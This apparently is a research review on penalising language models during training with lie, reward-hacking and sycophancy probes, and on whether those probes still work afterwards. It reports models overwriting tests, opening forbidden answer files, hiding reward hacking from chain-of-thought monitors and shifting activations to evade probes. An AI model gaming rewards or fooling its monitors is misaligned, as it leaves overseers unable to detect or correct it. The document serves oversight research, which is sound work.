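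Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so these models evaded it through what they wrote rather than by changing their internals. Many of the undetected lies still scored well above honest replies, so an overseer who set a lower threshold would have caught them, but with more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90% for any detector used this way. The lies in their data directly contradicted the background facts, which makes them about the easiest kind of lie to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues' median probe caught only 40% of lies about hidden goals, and no recall figure exists for truthful manipulation. A developer who penalised manipulation today would therefore probably be using a detector with recall in the range where GRPO produced evasion.

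### Probes for cheating

In 2026 Goodfire built probes for reward hacking and then used such probes in training. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks. It defines reward hacking broadly, including cases where a model copies a remembered solution when told to work the problem out. The researchers used a few artificial coding examples to find a direction in the models' activations that accompanies this behaviour. They report that their probes caught cases that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed. Their proposed uses include halting a run in the middle of a hack and finding the faulty tasks that encourage hacking.

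The second step came on 5 November. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on an arithmetic game. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target but was given only a range that contained it. A second file held the exact target, and the prompt forbade the model to open it. An honest model could still earn full reward, because the target was always the lowest number in the range.

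Ordinary training raised the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then changed the reward for each attempt from $r$ to

$$r' = r - \lambda s,$$

where $s$ measures how far the attempt's highest probe score lies above the average for 32 attempts at the same problem, in standard deviations. With $\lambda$ at its full value of 0.4, an attempt 1.5 standard deviations above average loses 0.6. This nearly eliminated the peeking, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly by the end. Penalising a random direction had no such effect. Simply discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one run out of three.

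The effect carried over to chess puzzles that came with a forbidden answer file. The original model opened the file 30% of the time. Models that had learned to peek in the arithmetic game opened it 99% of the time, while those trained with the probe penalty opened it at most 0.4% of the time.

### Did the probe still work afterwards?

Fel and colleagues ask separately whether the original probe still works and whether a new probe trained on the altered model does. The original probe's accuracy depended on how the penalty was applied. In one version, training could lower the penalty directly by adjusting the activations that the probe reads, and accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, little better than guessing. In the other versions, the probe's score only changed the reward, and accuracy was 87% to 90%. A new linear probe reached 97% to 98% in every version.

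This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one an overseer faces. The researchers gave each trained model transcripts written by the original model and checked whether the probes could detect the forbidden actions in them. The results show that a trained model still represents the old kind of cheating when it reads about it, but a probe could miss a new kind of cheating by the trained model itself, which by then rarely opened the file.

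Longer training can also make a probe worse than chance. In a separate experiment on harmful answers, Fel and colleagues let training act directly on the activations for 400 updates. The original probe's AUROC fell to 30%, so it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. A new probe again recovered most of the signal.

For sycophancy, the researchers used a different penalty on models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These models became more sycophantic when they learned to prefer a strong model's replies to a weak model's, although an AI judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples. Filtering the data therefore barely helped. The penalty instead targeted how much the model's preference between two replies *depended* on sycophancy:

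$$\text{penalty} = \big[(\nabla s \cdot v)\,(h \cdot v)\big]^2.$$

Here $v$ is the sycophancy direction, $h \cdot v$ is how much of it the activation contains, and $\nabla s \cdot v$ is how much the preference $s$ would shift if the activation contained slightly more of it. If the two factors are 2 and 0.5, the penalty is 1. If the second falls to 0, so does the penalty, although the model still represents sycophancy as strongly as before. With this penalty, sycophancy stayed near its earlier level and the models kept most of their gains from training. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 98.1% to 93.1%, and a new probe's AUROC remained perfect.

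A penalty like this would suit the shopping adviser better than one for representing the commission at all. The developer wants the commission to stop affecting the advice, but the overseer still needs to see it in the adviser's activations. However, the penalty can also reach zero because $h \cdot v$ does, which sometimes happened in one of the paper's image experiments. In those cases, the model stopped representing the unwanted feature at that layer, and even a new, more flexible probe could not find it.

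These models are all roughly 1/300th the size of the leading ones, according to Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results will hold at the larger scale.

### A less favourable result

The same month, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reported much more evasion in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. In most runs, the model learned to overwrite them even when a probe or an AI judge penalised this. With the probe, the models first exploited errors that the probe had made from the start. Later, their activations also shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores for the same text, even though the penalty affected only the reward.

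A detector's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random did at least as well as real detectors of similar or higher accuracy, because random mistakes contain no pattern for a model to learn.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the disagreement. In the arithmetic game, the model could earn full reward honestly, whereas Qwen3-4B could solve only about 20% of the programming problems when training began. Wong and colleagues found that, without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in reward hacking, but only 60% of those on an easier set did. They also tested the probe on what the trained models wrote, which is closer to an overseer's situation. On this evidence, a penalty is safer when the model has an honest way to succeed, which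 an adviser rewarded only for selling machine A to people who would be better off with B does not have.

Dropping flagged attempts from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the shift in activations but did not stop the hacking, because the models could still exploit the probe's existing errors.

### Fixing what the features reveal

When training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic never used the SAE features it monitored as a direct training signal, but it sometimes fixed training problems it found by monitoring them. No reward depended on a feature, so the model could not increase its reward by suppressing one.

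Even so, fixing problems this way can select for manipulation that the tools miss. Suppose 20 training tasks reward an adviser for pressuring customers, and a manipulation feature is active in 15 of them. The developer repairs those 15. The adviser now learns to pressure customers from the other five, in ways the feature doesn't detect. There is less manipulation than before, which is a gain, but the feature would have caught three-quarters of it at the start and now catches none. The feature's inactivity therefore doesn't prove that the repairs succeeded. Fel and colleagues mention a similar indirect selection pressure, which arises when developers adjust rewards after seeing a hack.

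The pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a penalty, because it comes from a limited number of human decisions rather than from every attempt the model makes. But it grows each time the developer repeats the cycle with the same tools.

A rule against direct use can also be broken by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the system that set its rewards. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

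### Should anyone train on internal evidence?

Some safety researchers call using a detector in training "the most forbidden technique". Their worry has a precedent in written reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward produced better-behaved agents at first, but with too much optimisation the agents kept reward hacking and their reasoning no longer revealed it. A developer who spoils the chain of thought can still check the activations, but one who spoils those as well may have nothing left to check. If a developer penalises bad internal signals and then stops seeing them, it can't easily tell whether the behaviour has gone or only the signal. Critics also expect companies to adopt any method that seems to cure reward hacking without first proving that their detectors still work.

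Nanda argues the opposite in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He says all training rewards an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, and he sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but not on internals. Some goals may be much easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should behave well for the right reasons and not because it thinks someone is watching. He also argues that training tends to find the easiest solution, so a detector only has to be harder to evade than honest behavior is to learn. Finally, he doubts that interpretability is yet reliable enough as an independent check for losing that check to be the decisive objection.

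Nanda defends research, not immediate use in the largest models, and he shares part of the critics' concern. He is more worried about developers who keep retraining the probe while the model trains, because this puts pressure on the model to become hard to probe at all. Fel and colleagues saw something like this in a toy network from which they repeatedly erased an unwanted concept. When they updated the erasure at least every ten steps, a linear probe could find almost no trace of the concept, but a small neural network could still read it, and the toy network used it as much as ever.

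The experiments so far don't settle the dispute, but they are evidence against both the claim that penalties always destroy detectors and the hope that a good detector makes penalties safe. For manipulation, the critics currently have the better argument, because the detectors are weak and a judge deciding whether an adviser manipulated someone needs at least one source of evidence that the adviser's training has not shaped.

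### Keeping a detector in reserve

A developer who trains on a detector should therefore keep other detectors out of training. A *held-out detector* is one that never influences training, whether through rewards, the choice of data or decisions about which version of the model to keep. It should also work differently from the training detector. When Wong and colleagues trained models against one AI judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training fell by 30% to 34%. Those judges shared a prompt and probably many weaknesses. A probe with different training data, a natural language autoencoder and reruns with changed facts are less likely to fail together, but a developer should test this, for example by training model organisms against one tool and measuring how much worse the others become.

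The detector used in training should affect only the reward, and training should have no direct way to alter the activations the detector reads. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an earlier project on reducing false statements, reports that its probe still worked as a monitor after being used as a source of reward. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model helps keep the probe working, but Cundy and Gleave's results show that the model can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies when run on the frozen copy.

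After training, the developer should test every detector again on fresh cases with known answers before a judge relies on it. Old transcripts aren't enough, because the model may no longer behave as it did in them. For the shopping adviser, the developer could give one copy of the newly trained model a secret commission on machine A and another copy the same commission on both machines. After checking with reruns that the money affects only the first copy's advice, the developer could count how many of the affected remarks each detector flags. If a detector's recall was 80% before training and is 30% now, its clean report on the real adviser is much weaker evidence that the adviser isn't being manipulative.
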